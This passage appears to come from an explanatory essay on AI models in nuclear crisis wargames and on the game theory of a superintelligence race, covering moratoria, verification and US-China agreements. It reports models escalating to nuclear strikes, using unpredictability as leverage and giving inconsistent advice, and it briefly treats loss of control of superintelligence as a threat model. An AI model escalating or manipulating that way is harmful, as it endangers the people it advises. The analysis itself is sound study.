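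They ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, since his players had both a menu of moves and a way to win. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately. Still, their result makes it hard to blame the training data alone, because that did not change when Red received its orders. The training data may explain why a player ordered to win turns to nuclear weapons instead of bargaining.

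The largest body of evidence comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, with no opponent or score. The models gave about 380,000 answers in total. On the escalation questions, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

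The gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent is partly due to what each study measures. Jensen and colleagues count answers, while Payne counts games with at least one strike. His games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one, which would explain about half of the gap. Alarming language probably accounts for little of the rest. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by at most 8 for any model. An opponent who keeps advancing and a score that penalizes restraint are likelier causes, but nobody has yet tested them separately.

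The same benchmark also showed that the models' advice was inconsistent, which makes it unreliable whether or not it is aggressive. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The advice also varied by country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

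### Comparing the models with WOPR

Purtilo's joke is fair in one respect. WOPR gives up a war it cannot win, while Payne's models never made concessions when they were losing. But WOPR is no more restrained than they are until the last few minutes of the film, and it stops only after simulating every war from both sides. Payne's models each played one side of one crisis, a turn at a time, and their memory covered only that game. They could not learn from earlier games, as WOPR does, and under Payne's rules the crisis did not always end in ruin.

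The models were also playing characters, since Payne gave each leader a biography. Beta's described a cunning man with a taste for dramatic gestures, and when Gemini played Beta, it described its "reputation for unpredictability" as a tool. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, which suggests that the biographies don't fully explain the models' behavior. League and Dawson saw models follow a script more literally in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. A fairer comparison with WOPR would have a model play both sides of a crisis many times, count a nuclear exchange as a loss for both, and only then decide whether to fight.

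Crick (2026) argues in *Which games not to play* that the harder question in the film is what NORAD should never have delegated to WOPR. He points to the officer in the opening scene, whose hesitation NORAD treats as a defect. Choosing a military adviser by its record in Payne's games without deadlines would repeat the mistake, because it would favor Claude, which won all six of its games against the other models, over the more hesitant GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its games.

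The match between two copies of GPT-5.2 was the only game that resembled WOPR's advice. It lasted the full 40 turns, neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the balance of territory ended less than half a point from zero. When GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint against Claude and Gemini, which did not hold back, it lost every time.

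## When refusing to race works, and when it takes an agreement

One reader of Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* objected to the line, replying that the only winning move is "agreement" and that there is "quite some difference" between that and not playing. Unlike refusing to play, an agreement requires at least one other state. WOPR doesn't need one because it plays both sides. The reader also asked how so many parties could ever reach a treaty, since treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had gone so badly. The exchange had begun with a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character who says he had proposed "agreement at any price" foresees two strategic computers growing without limit on either side of the ocean.

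### Three versions of one race

An invented example shows when the difference matters. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one races alone, it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case each state loses 100. Otherwise the racer gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *q*, which is higher than *p* because both cut corners. Otherwise each has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which averages out to 0. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three pairs of values for *p* and *q*.

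| | *p* = 5%, *q* = 10% | *p* = 12%, *q* = 20% | *p* = 30%, *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −3.2 | −23 |
| It pauses alone | −14.5 | −20.8 | −37 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 | −50 |

With the lowest risks, racing is the dominant strategy. A state does better by racing whether the other pauses (4.5 against 0) or races (−10 against −14.5). Both therefore race and get −10, although both would get 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve it, because each state would do better by breaking the promise. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 4.5 for racing alone.

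The middle column is a trust game. A state that expects the other to pause will pause too (0 against −3.2). If it expects the other to race, it will also race, though racing is only slightly better (−20 against −20.8). Since neither state gains by cheating on a partner that pauses, an agreement only has to convince each state that the other will pause.

When the risks are highest, pausing is the dominant strategy, because a state does better by pausing than by racing whether its rival pauses (0 against −23) or races (−37 against −50). In this case a government should follow WOPR's advice and refuse to race. But if the rival races anyway, the state that paused still gets −37, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would harm it too.

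A state gains by racing against a paused rival only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Once the rival is racing, the total danger matters less than how much a second racer adds to it. When *p* is 12 percent, joining is worthwhile if *q* is below 20.8 percent. A government can therefore believe the race is very dangerous and still join, if it thinks its own entry adds little to the danger.

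### How much room there is for a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model to work out when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. Two of them, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

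The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. In the formulas, it determines how reliably a lead turns into a win.

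In the model, racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about the extra danger from racing, so they support the figure only loosely. The model also assumes that a state that pauses and then wins runs no risk.

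Four "worlds" result. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

The paper's formulas place each world according to the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good winning would be. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two illustrated levels, both states race when the ratio is below about 1.6. They are in Trust from there up to about 8.9, and both pause beyond that. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Subversion needs a large gap between the states. If the leader would win 88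 percent of the time when both made the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does once the ratio passes about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6.

By these figures, a government that took the 15 percent seriously and equated the catastrophe with extinction would have little reason to race against a paused rival, because most people would consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Yet Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They do not estimate how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, but they argue that states act on perceptions and that the perceived harm is rising, so the room may grow. Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year.

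Much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and little of it concerns what Chinese leaders think. American policy has also moved the other way since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

The model also understates what a state would give up in a real moratorium, because a state that pauses in the model can still finish first. Under the assumptions above, it does so about 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to Grace's advice to cross the ice carefully than to Tegmark's halt.

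### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. He studies the end of the race, when each state must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. If the AGI is aligned, the first to deploy gets its value and the other gets little or nothing. If it is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin, even the one that waited. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a state deploys first or comes second, so it cancels out when the state compares the two.

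In symbols, let *V* be the value of the AGI, π the probability that it is aligned, *D* the cost of ruin and *I* the cost of deployment. If the loser gets nothing:

- the first to deploy expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the other expects −(1 − π)*D*

Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deployment is worth its risks only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

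With invented values of 80 percent for the chance of alignment, 5 for the deployment cost and 100 for the ruin, the region runs from 6.25 to 31.25. Doubling the ruin to 200 raises the upper end to 56.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits can avoid the ruin, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

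Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe in its own hands and an 80 percent chance in its rival's. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, getting there first is worth an extra 10 to it, because that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If it counts the loss as 200, getting there first is worth an extra 20. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people who have justified racing this way. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right.

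Tan's result depends on assuming, in the terms of the earlier example, that a second racer adds no danger, and on comparing deploying first only with coming second. He leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Inside the suicide region, deploying has a negative expected payoff, so a state that was confident its rival would hold back would prefer to hold back too. This makes the race a trust game in which neither state trusts the other. Tan comes close to accepting this. He treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and he expects a leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far behind to "step off the ledge" and work on safety.

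He thinks voluntary pauses will probably fail because they don't change the payoffs. One of his remedies is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the ruin, which he admits nobody could pay if the ruin is global. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the states would stop deploying too early only if the loser got about 44 percent of it, and an equal split would remove any reason to be first.

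### How much trust a pause needs

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence implies that the race is a trust game. States are told to race because superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. If so, a rival would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished, as Aguirre also warns. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy. A state that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

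The last danger is the least likely to restrain everyone, since a ruler who expected to be in charge might welcome it. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that thinks losing control is very unlikely, and does not expect to be attacked, is still in the prisoner's dilemma of the first column, whatever the true risk. Katzke and Futerman show that people who believe in a decisive advantage ought to fear the race, but not that these people actually fear it.

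Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if China might still cheat.

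For this reason they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone holdout gets 0. A state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will. In the middle column of the table above, it needs more than a 1 in 5 chance. But the required chance rises steeply near the border with the prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 15 percent, the states are still in a trust game, but each needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will hold back.

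In a trust game, the players' beliefs about each other can alone determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they urge Washington not to provoke it. If they are right, American leaders may be giving China a reason to race when they say it will not stop.

### Verification, other players and cheating

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. The problem is worst when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as with AI in general. A superintelligence project might be easier to check, since it would need the very largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. A state could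 also keep its military computing at other sites, so that inspections wouldn't expose it. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting".

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how inspections worked for weapons that could be counted. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction. American inspectors also spent 13 years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, which still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. They could measure and X-ray containers leaving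 the factory, but could not move freely inside it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside a plant in Utah.

Inspectors at a data centre's gate could not distinguish permitted work from forbidden work in this way. The same chips can train a commercial model or a superintelligence, so they would need to know something about what the chips were computing, and that is the information companies and governments most want to hide.

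The INF Treaty also had trouble with cheating and with outsiders. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty had a commission to discuss complaints but no penalty for violations, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely.

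Both countries could tolerate a slow response, because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A state that found out late that its rival was close to superintelligence might have no time to respond. Tan warns that good monitoring could make matters worse, because a trailing state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. He would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize.

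Katzke and Futerman rely on a simpler deterrent. If one state cheated, the other would see it and start racing again. In the middle column of the table, this threat is barely credible, since racing in reply gains only 0.8. In the last column it is not credible, because a state would rather pause alone (−37) than join a race (−50). No well-informed state would cheat in that case, but one that underestimated the danger might, and the agreement would need some other penalty to deter it.

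More participants make all of this harder. Roussel and colleagues model two states and expect that adding others would leave less room for a moratorium. If a state depends on three others, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is 73 percent. That is enough for a state that needs a 20 percent chance, but not for one that needs 80 percent. Governments also have to get their own companies to comply, and an American president who signs an agreement may have a successor who opposes it.

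### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI of every kind, and the Chinese statement called the "AI Dialogue". Both texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in or by November.

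Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

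The Shenzhen understanding concerns who decides to launch, and neither it nor the September measures limit what either country may build. The incident channel could still be useful, since a state that hears about its rival's accidents better understands the risks they share. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding and that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.
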